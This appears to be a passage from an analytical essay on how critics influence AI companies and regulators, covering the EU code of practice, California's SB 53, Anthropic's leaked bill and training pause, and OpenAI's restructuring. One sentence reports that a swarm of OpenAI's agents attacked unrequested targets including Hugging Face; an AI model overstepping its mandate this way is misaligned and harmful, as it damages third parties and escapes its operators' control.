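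The Commission's AI Office ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and rights groups, joined to comment on it. Three drafts came out between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent critic of AI development, led the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. He therefore helped write the text, a far greater role than an advisory council normally gets, although the Commission kept the power to approve or reject the result.

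The number of participants is a poor measure of who could be heard. Companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments and joined large online meetings in which few could speak. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Some of this inequality came from the Act itself, which let the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up the code but gave civil society only a supporting role.

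Separate workshops had some justification, since only the companies could explain how a proposed test would fit into their work. But the workshops risked giving them the same advantage that business commenters had in American rulemaking, and perhaps nobody else in the room could check the companies' figures.

The treatment of discrimination shows most clearly how critics with different concerns fared. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control. The third draft put discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights on a separate list of risks that companies did not have to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested, and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting.

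The final code restored part of what the rights groups had lost. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society when they decide which systemic risks a model poses. But only four risks automatically count as systemic and must always go through the full assessment: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

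Company lobbying could explain this result, but so could the wording of the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, so a lawyer could argue in good faith that discrimination belongs under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The chairs may also have worried more about catastrophe than about discrimination. The drafts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

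The code requires independent outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, a demand that critics worried about catastrophe kept but their counterparts in California lost. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched in good time and found no qualified evaluator. These exceptions leave much to the company's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues have the same worry about the code more broadly. They find that it demands extensive precautions against misuse and cyberattacks, but that industry's discretion in applying such rules could weaken them.

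By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. So many companies may have signed because the code was easy to accept, or because they preferred a known set of rules to arguing with the Commission case by case. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one large company expected the code to be a real constraint.

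### Cheap demands and costly ones

In California, the demands that burdened companies least fared best. Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection survived in some form, but a dedicated regulator, the ban on releasing dangerous models and large fines did not. Few of these burdens fall on lawmakers, but lawmakers suffer politically when companies fight a bill, so the pattern broadly fits S2.

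Expense doesn't explain every change, though. Telling the state about a stolen model costs almost nothing, yet that duty was narrowed sharply. Protecting contractors who report dangers and letting the attorney general read the redacted parts of a safety plan are also cheap. Like audits, these provisions would have let outsiders learn things the company had not chosen to tell them. The provisions that survived best let the company write its own account of its safety. Critics may therefore find that companies fight hard over demands for information, even when meeting them would cost little.

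The main disclosure rule also required little that was new. In May 2024, more than a year before SB 53, all five companies that the Public Press lists as covered by it had promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks. The law probably changed little about what the most careful of them published. But it turned the promise into a legal duty backed by a fine, which matters most for a company that would otherwise have let its promise lapse. Woodside defends transparency for a different reason, as "evidence-generating policy" that can show lawmakers where stricter rules are needed. That argument depends on officials getting honest information, so the loss of audits weakened it.

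Costly demands aren't always the safest ones either. Amodei argues that an agency with unlimited power to block a model may become lenient because nobody makes it justify its decisions, while one that has to persuade a court may investigate more rigorously. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the advocates who attacked the federal bill feared it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei's point is reasonable, but a court needs evidence, and before a model is released, the company holds most of it. Requiring the government to go to court would work much better alongside the audits that California dropped.

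California and Europe both provide some support for E2. California probably would not have passed SB 53 in 2025 without safety groups' fight for a stronger bill the year before, and Bengio and his fellow chairs wrote much of the European code themselves. But the critics who gained most were those worried about catastrophe. Both California bills focused on catastrophic harm from the start, so they offered little to people concerned about biased decisions or lost jobs, and the European code treated those concerns as secondary.

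Even the critics focused on catastrophic risk won a law that largely lets companies set their own safety standards. Under SB 53, a developer can be punished for breaking its own published plan, but it may change a plan it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

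## How AI companies respond to invited advice and to outside pressure

Because California's law lets AI companies write their own safety plans, anyone who wants a stricter plan has to persuade or pressure the company. Some people are invited to give advice, when a company surveys the public or convenes a panel. Others rely on leaks, open letters and appeals to officials. Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with both invited advice and outside pressure in the past few years, which allows a rough comparison of what each has changed.

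### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Anthropic ran an early exercise of this sort in 2023 with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Later, an AI system uses the principles to choose the better of two answers. Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the rules that won support across groups that otherwise voted differently, merged duplicates and reworded the results as training principles.

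About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's list forbade bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. In a standard test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine characteristics covered, including disability.

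Few consultations make their influence this easy to measure. The second model shows what the company would have produced without public input, so the difference in bias reflects the public's effect on a model's behavior and not only on a document. But the public's model was a research experiment that Anthropic did not sell. The clearest change to a commercial product came in March 2024, when the company said it had added a disability rights principle from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

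OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to rank possible answers to questions on disputed subjects, and compared their rankings with those a model produced by applying the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent and says that participants originally came from more than 50 countries.

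OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec. According to Longterm Wiki, it adopted some, deferred some and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The adopted changes included new guidance on political content. OpenAI refused to let its models write political material tailored to particular people, because someone could use it to target voters on a large scale. It accepted in principle a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, but deferred the change until it had done more research and product work.

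The advice a company gets can depend heavily on whom it asks. The survey led to a proposal to allow erotica, but less than six months later OpenAI's council of well-being experts unanimously opposed "Adult Mode". A company that consults both groups can cite whichever one suits it, although in this case OpenAI ended up taking the position the experts wanted.

OpenAI had published the Spec before it ran the survey, so outsiders could already see what the company intended. That makes the changes better evidence of influence than most adopted recommendations. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements should lead to a change. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

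Neither company asked participants whether it should build more powerful models, how fast, or who should be able to stop it. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and most had presumably never campaigned against AI. The exercises therefore show that a company will change its models' rules on invited advice when doing so means giving up little, as premise S2 of the sceptical argument predicts. They can't show how it would respond if asked to give up something it valued.

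Most companies that develop AI do less than that. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what official guidance expects from participation with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and civil society groups, which attribute five benefits to involving outsiders: giving them some power over decisions, understanding how a system will work in its social setting, anticipating risks, building understanding and trust, and letting the public scrutinise the system. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

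Companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making the product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Kallina and colleagues conclude that this largely fails to deliver the benefits described in the guidance. Software firms have consulted their customers for decades, but that tradition has no obvious place for people who will never buy the product, such as job applicants it screens out. The study is limited as evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI because it covered many industries and drew 99 of its 130 respondents from an online pool of paid research participants. The researchers couldn't filter that pool directly for people who work on AI, so they relied partly on respondents' own descriptions of their experience.

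### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic received uninvited advice in October 2026. On the 16th, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Readers could compare the draft with the company's public position from June, when it urged Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

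Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc reports that no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would examine models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. The AI company could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on what they found.

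Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies two main weaknesses in the draft. Evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The draft also required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, on models that escape containment and on the use of AI to automate AI research.

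The complaint about preemption, the overriding of state laws, was about how far Anthropic's draft went. FRONTIER would also override state laws on the most advanced AI, including California's SB 53, but Anthropic's draft included language meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, argued that this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

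Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said Anthropic would make it clearer that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds, which came from California law. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for blocking models but said it shouldn't be so high that the government could never use that power.

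Mowshowitz replied that the whole approach was the problem, rather than a few clauses. Cimino had compared blocking a model to urgent action on workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went much further than Cimino in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments by the developer, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the company, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to slow development when safety lags.

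| Issue | October draft | What Amodei supported on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal law overrides several kinds of state AI safety rule | Federal law mainly sets a minimum; states can go further in most areas |
| Who tests models | Evaluators certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Stopping a model | Commerce must convince a court of an imminent catastrophe | Government can block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process |
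| AI that improves AI | Some provisions | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones |

In his December reply to a critic, which 凤凰网 translated, Amodei also admitted that the draft's preemption wording was too broad and that the company shouldn't have made its ideas look like a complete bill. He had not read the draft because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to get a law passed. He repeated that Anthropic would support the five measures.

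These are all promises, and so far they have led to principles rather than new legislative text. In October, Cimino said the company would update its draft language. In December, Amodei wrote that he was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislation again, and that a looser framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better. The promised rewrite may therefore never appear, even if Anthropic keeps its other promises. Critics have changed what the company says it wants, but any change in the law depends on Congress, and outsiders can't yet compare drafts to see which clauses changed.

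The critics can't take credit for all five measures either. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators in September, a month before the leak. Amodei says that in mid-2026, without anyone pressing it, the company moved from supporting only disclosure to supporting tests and audits that could block a release. The changes most likely to reflect the leak are the ones where the November essay contradicts the October draft, especially on preemption and the licensing of evaluators.

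Amodei's admission that he hadn't read a bill his staff were showing to Congress is more persuasive than his claim that his company adopted strict policies on its own initiative, because a chief executive has much less reason to make such an admission. If the admission is true, the leak may have worked by drawing his attention to a draft he would have disliked anyway. The critics would still have influenced the company, but more by winning an argument inside it than by forcing it to retreat.

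### The statement and the training delay

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety and its allies released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the open letter declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic began selling shares to the public the next day, raising over $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. By 30 November more than 1,000 people had signed the letter, and that day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

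Amodei gave a reason for the delay other than the statement. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) before training its next models. The delay would run from November to January and give staff time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred. He did not say when the company had made the decision.

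The statement could have had an effect, but the dates leave little time for it. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, training would originally have started between 20 and 30 November. Anthropic could then have changed its plans after the 18th, but only at very short notice for such an expensive project. A longer delay would put the original start earlier, possibly before the statement came out.

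Two months earlier, in September, Amodei (2026) had also argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. This doesn't contradict his later denial, because an incident at another company can change someone's general view without triggering a particular delay.

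Politics may also explain the timing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. A company that expected stricter legislation had good reason to publish its own proposals first and to show that it was already following them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Companies usually say little in public while they are selling shares, which may explain the timing of the announcement, whatever caused the delay.

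A more sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the pause might be a normal part of Anthropic's schedule, because the company might have just finished the first stage of training some models and be about to use its computing power to refine them. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Embedded evaluators with access to the training schedule could settle the question, if their agreement allowed them to publish their findings.

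The statement's most likely effect was on how Anthropic presented the delay, and perhaps on how soon it did so. A company that more than 1,000 people have just called unsafe has an obvious motive to announce a sacrifice it has made for safety. But critics had been influencing the debate for much longer than twelve days. Amodei and many of his staff had signed the July statement asking for tools to slow development. If years of argument by critics helped persuade those employees, and the employees helped persuade him, then critics contributed to the delay in a way that comparing dates in November would not show.

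The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the delay matters for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is shorter than the postponement because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

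A less noticed promise in the same essay might do more. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasters call these estimates highly uncertain. They also want a pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow development, so they judge Anthropic's steps by a much more demanding standard than Amodei does.

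Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of safety. However soon a model arrives, better protection for its weights reduces the chance that someone will steal it. If the weights are better protected after the six weeks, the delay could reduce risk considerably while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities appear.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay on different grounds. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast the race went. His objection concerns normative legitimacy, and a longer delay wouldn't resolve it. The five measures might resolve it, since several would move decisions from Anthropic to the government, but only once a legislature makes them binding.

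### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring is a clearer case of critics changing a company's plan, because the company published its plan and then reversed the central part. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which later controlled the company that makes its products. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the non-profit to keep shares in the business but give up control. Critics feared this would remove the only body with a duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns.

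Critics of OpenAI's planned restructuring had no seat on its board, but they could appeal to officials with legal power over it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked them to do so in an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". A coalition of Californian non-profits and foundations made similar requests. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival company, was already suing to block the plan.

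In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. That October both officials allowed an amended restructuring to go ahead on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can order the company to halt the release of a model. The non-profit also appoints the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

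Many critics were still dissatisfied. The new structure removed the cap on investors' profits, and with it the promise that anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The two boards had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect, so the non-profit may be slow to overrule a company that its own directors help run. The conditions changed the text of OpenAI's governing rules but will affect risk only if the committee is willing to stop a profitable release.

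We also can't tell how much the critics changed what the attorneys general did. Reviewing such a transaction was part of their job, and Musk's lawsuit independently made the original plan riskier for OpenAI. But the letters gave two small teams of state lawyers detailed arguments from people who had worked there, and the publicity made it harder for the officials to approve the plan quietly.

In 2025, OpenAI also convened a commission of community leaders to recommend how its non-profit should use its resources. After the commission reported, OpenAI created a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations. By contrast, officials who could block the deal got a say over who controls the company. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the commission, because OpenAI chose to ask it about philanthropy and not about control.

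### Radical flanks

Outside pressure can also work indirectly, by changing how people see the critics whom a company or government is willing to meet. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group raises or lowers support for moderate groups with similar aims. After protesters block its entrance, a company might negotiate more willingly with people who want audits, or it might decide that everyone who worries about AI is dangerous.

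*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how extreme the second group's demands and methods were. When the second group used radical methods, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, although the description of the moderates stayed the same. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands on their own had no such effect.

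Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside an experiment. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, they surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The increase was small, and the researchers could not randomly choose who heard about the protest.

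No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI protest, so the evidence consists of analogies and individual cases. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Its methods were unpopular and the group said it had failed, but the research organisation Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the lab's report about AI, told Transformer that the effect can also be negative, especially when violence tarnishes a whole movement.

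AI campaigners have mostly avoided radical methods. In 2025 a few went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race march, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to belong to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI, another campaign group, condemned violence. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement would risk associating respectable AI safety organisations with cranks.

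The experiments give campaigners limited guidance. A demand to ban superintelligence is radical, but most people who make it use petitions and lawful marches. In the experiments, combining a radical demand with moderate tactics did not help moderate groups. The experiments also measured public support, while an AI company may care more about its staff, its investors and a few legislators. A better test would randomly assign people in those positions to read about a blockade, an orderly march or no protest, and then ask whether they would accept a moderate group's proposal for outside audits. It would be difficult to recruit enough of them, and harder still to know whether they would do what they said.

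### Do the two routes need each other?

Several of these cases suggest that critics win substantial concessions when someone combines pressure with detailed knowledge. The leak put pressure on Anthropic, but the criticism that followed was effective because people such as Calvin, who had helped negotiate legislation, could read the draft clause by clause and compare it with other bills. In the OpenAI case, former employees knew what the non-profit's control was supposed to guarantee, and the attorneys general could use that knowledge to set conditions. Without legal power behind it, the same letter might not have led to any changes.

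Invited advisers can benefit from pressure in the same way. Once the well-being council's opposition to "Adult Mode" reached a newspaper, launching the product would have done OpenAI more harm. People with access can also find problems that protesters would never see. For instance, OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review.

Not every change requires both invited advice and outside pressure. Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution without any campaign demanding it, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in the same way, but those changes threatened neither company's plans. The attorneys general might also have imposed similar conditions without hearing from any critic. The case for combining advice and pressure is therefore strongest when a change threatens a company's plans and the official who could compel it lacks inside knowledge, as is true of most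 decisions about releasing an advanced model.

Invited advice and outside pressure can also interfere with each other. Advisers who want to keep their access may avoid supporting a hostile campaign, and a company may treat outside critics as enemies. In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena the communications of several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Encode denied that Musk had funded it, and its staff saw the subpoena as intimidation. A small group that faces legal bills for speaking out may prefer to advise quietly on a panel, or stop working on the subject.

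Companies also face pressure from people who want fewer restrictions. In his December reply, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei recalls that during the fight over SB 1047 an investor tried to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright by making an extreme threat, which Amodei compares to the Mafia's. He complains that safety advocates were attacking the company at the same time for asking to amend the bill. If critics attack a company just as fiercely after it makes a concession, its managers may conclude that conceding gains them nothing. But if critics welcome every partial concession, they use up their pressure on the ones that are easy to make. Critics can reduce both risks by stating beforehand which change they want and what they will do if they get it. The November statement made that harder because it called on readers to reject Anthropic's conduct without naming any step that would have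 led its signatories to withdraw the charge.

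## Trust, commitment and whether compromises last

If a company agrees to a change that critics have asked for, the critics still need some reason to expect the company to keep its word after a rival releases a better model or investors grow impatient. Premise E3 is that compromises last longer when the people who could overturn them have accepted them. Few compromises over AI are old enough to test this, so much of the evidence comes from American environmental rules, peace agreements and large legislative reforms.

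### Trust and commitment

Trust is the belief that somebody will keep their side of a bargain, and trustworthiness is whether they actually would. Critics can trust a company that would break its promise under pressure, or distrust one that would keep it. A credible commitment doesn't depend on trust, because breaking it would hurt the company so much that even an unscrupulous one would keep it. A company that only promises to test its models before release is asking critics to trust it. The promise becomes a credible commitment if the company also deposits $1 billion with an outside body, which keeps the money if the company skips a test.

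Repeated contact mainly builds trust. In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency invites representatives of affected groups onto a committee that tries to agree on a draft regulation before public comment. Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 participants in these negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Freeman and Langbein (2000) report in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* that as participants came to know and trust one another, they cared less about the committee's ground rules and did more of their business in informal conversations.

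Contact with a company is limited evidence that it can be trusted, since a company that behaves well while its promises are easy to keep may not do so when they become hard to keep. Contact can still create a mild commitment if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a company would gain 30 units of benefit at once by breaking a promise, but lose 10 at every later meeting because the other side cooperates less. It then has a reason to keep the promise only if it expects more than three further meetings. Advisers whom a company convenes for a single product launch lack this protection.

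Disclosure lets critics compare what a company promised with what it did, and gives the company more to lose from breaking a promise if customers, staff or officials react. But a company that writes its own disclosures can leave out the embarrassing part, so critics also need inspectors who can see the records. Amodei's proposed evaluators would work inside AI companies with what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls "employee-like access". They would strengthen a commitment only if they could publish their findings or take them to someone able to impose a penalty.

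The EPA's committees show how trust without such checks can put critics at a disadvantage. No environmental representative reported having all the necessary information, while business representatives reported having it in 70 per cent of their answers. When participants explained why information was missing, they said in 31 per cent of their answers that somebody had it and had not shared it.

An agency can also break its promises. *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) discusses a 1996 case in which companies that service student loans tried to hold the Department of Education to an official's promise to follow a committee's consensus. The court ruled that they couldn't enforce the promise because the law had created a consultation, not a contract. A campaign group relying on the same promise would have had no better claim.

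### When a group reopens a compromise

Whether a group reopens a compromise depends on what it could win, how likely it is to win and what the fight would cost. If p is its chance of success, it has a reason to fight when

p × (value of its preferred rule − value of the compromise) > cost of fighting.

Suppose critics value the AI law they want at 100 and the compromise they got at 60, and would lose 10 by campaigning to reopen the compromise.

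| Situation | p | Value of compromise | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compromise | 0.3 | 60 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | They fight, and gain 2 after costs |
| Engagement improves the compromise | 0.3 | 70 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | They stay, because fighting would lose them 1 |
| An election then brings in their allies | 0.5 | 70 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | They fight again, and gain 5 |

The same formula gives the lowest value at which critics will leave a compromise alone. It equals the value of their preferred rule minus (the cost of fighting ÷ p), where p is their chance of success. That minimum is about 67 when p is 0.3 and 80 when p is 0.5. An election that raises p can therefore undo an agreement even if nobody likes the agreement any less.

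The 10 points that engagement adds could come from a real concession, such as an outside audit, or from the critics' sense that they got a fair hearing. Either would make the compromise last longer, but only the concession would make AI safer. If critics settle only because they feel they got a fair hearing, the sceptics' premise S4 is true of them.

Companies can reopen compromises too. Suppose a company and its critics are dividing 100 points, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, and a side that fights has a 0.3 chance of winning everything and otherwise keeps its share. If a side loses 10 points by fighting, it will fight unless it already has about 67, and both sides can't have that many, so no division lasts. If it loses 20 points by fighting, it will settle for about 33, and any division that gives both sides at least that much holds. In a dispute like this, talking can't produce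 a lasting deal unless something also makes each side lose more by fighting, such as a slow legislative process or a penalty for breach. Engagement can do more when the two sides find a change that helps one more than it hurts the other, as Denver's planners and residents did.

A promise that one side can withdraw alone is the special case where p is 1. A company that would gain 30 by dropping a pledge has a reason to drop it unless it would also lose at least 30 by doing so.

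In the model, a failed attempt leaves the compromise unchanged, but campaigners who reopen a law may end up with a weaker one. The model also leaves out people who fight on principle when the odds are hopeless and people who accept a bad bargain because they are tired.

### Negotiated rules in court

Early supporters of negotiated rulemaking hoped it would prevent lawsuits, since the groups on a committee were often the ones that would otherwise have sued. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested this at the EPA. Opponents had challenged about 26 per cent of the rules the agency issued between 1987 and 1991. Officials and scholars had for years put the agency's rate at 80 per cent, but Coglianese found no analysis behind that figure. For significant rules under two major environmental laws, the rate was 35 per cent (77 of 220). Opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 completed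 negotiated rules.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation makes lawsuits more likely. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. But the figures don't support the idea that negotiation prevents lawsuits.

The lawsuits came from both participants in the negotiations and outsiders. An asbestos industry association signed a limited consensus on asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule. In the talks on wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals, so the parties agreed to list some as "of potential concern". Three chemical industry associations that had not been represented in the talks then sued over the list. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can even expand the range of conflicts.

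Philip Harter, the leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, replied that none of the challenged rules matched the consensus the participants had proposed. Freeman and Langbein infer that people sued because the EPA had departed from the agreement, or over something else in the rule. If so, the compromises may have been sound, but the agency had made no binding commitment to them. Coglianese had already objected to a similar claim by Harter, noting that outsiders had challenged rules the participants found acceptable. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001), he maintained that none of Harter's criticisms undercut his own findings.

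Schuck and Kochevar, who favour negotiation in suitable cases, conclude that nobody has thoroughly refuted Coglianese's findings. But they warn that the sample is small and that the EPA may have chosen to negotiate rules that were unusually likely to end in court. Coglianese thinks the agency tended to choose easier rules.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of whether a compromise lasted. Judges decided only two of the six challenges, upholding the asbestos rule and nearly all of a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground. In most of the other cases, the parties went back to negotiating over details. Coglianese found no lawsuit over the rule protecting farm workers from pesticides, but one party had walked out of the negotiations and Congress later postponed the compliance deadlines.

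Kerwin and Langbein found that participants in negotiated rulemaking were more satisfied with their rules than participants in conventional rulemaking, although the EPA was about equally responsive to both groups. Negotiation therefore raised perceived legitimacy among participants without clearly increasing their influence. The gain evidently wasn't large enough to stop people suing over a clause that would cost them money, and it did nothing for those who hadn't taken part.

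These results are consistent with E3, which applies only when everyone who could overturn a compromise has accepted it. They show that this condition is hard to meet when any affected company can go to court.

### Civil society in peace agreements

Peace agreements are a harsher test, because a party that regrets its compromise can go back to war. In *Anchoring the Peace*, Nilsson (2012) studied whether peace lasts longer when an agreement includes civil society, such as religious groups, women's organisations and human rights groups. According to a summary from the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, Nilsson examined 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004. In the 28 that gave civil society some role, the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64 per cent lower. Inclusion still mattered after Nilsson accounted for economic development and the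 war's length and intensity.

If an agreement that didn't include civil society had a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. Cutting the annual risk by 64 per cent, to 3.6 per cent, would raise the chance of lasting five years to about 83 per cent.

It is less certain that including civil society caused the difference. Governments and rebels who sincerely want peace may be more willing to invite other groups, in which case the peace might have lasted anyway. Groups strong enough to win a seat may also be strong enough to restrain the fighters without one. *Pushing the doors open* describes how civil society organisations in Sudan joined negotiations only after their protests had helped topple President Omar al-Bashir. Statistical controls can't fully solve this problem, because sincerity and organisational strength are hard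 to measure. *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* (Nilsson, 2026) lists the reasons for inclusion among the subjects that need more research.

Sudan also shows that a seat in government may give its holders little protection once power shifts. The civilian groups agreed to share power with the army in 2019. The army seized full control two years later, and in 2023 it went to war with the paramilitary force that had helped it seize power.

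Nilsson's measure of durability is narrower than the one that matters for AI policy. The study counted peace as lasting if the signatories stayed below 25 battle deaths a year, whether or not they carried out what they had agreed. Guatemala's civil war has not resumed since the 1996 settlement, which involved both civil society and political parties. But in 1999 voters rejected the constitutional changes needed to fulfil parts of that settlement, so some of what had been agreed never came into force.

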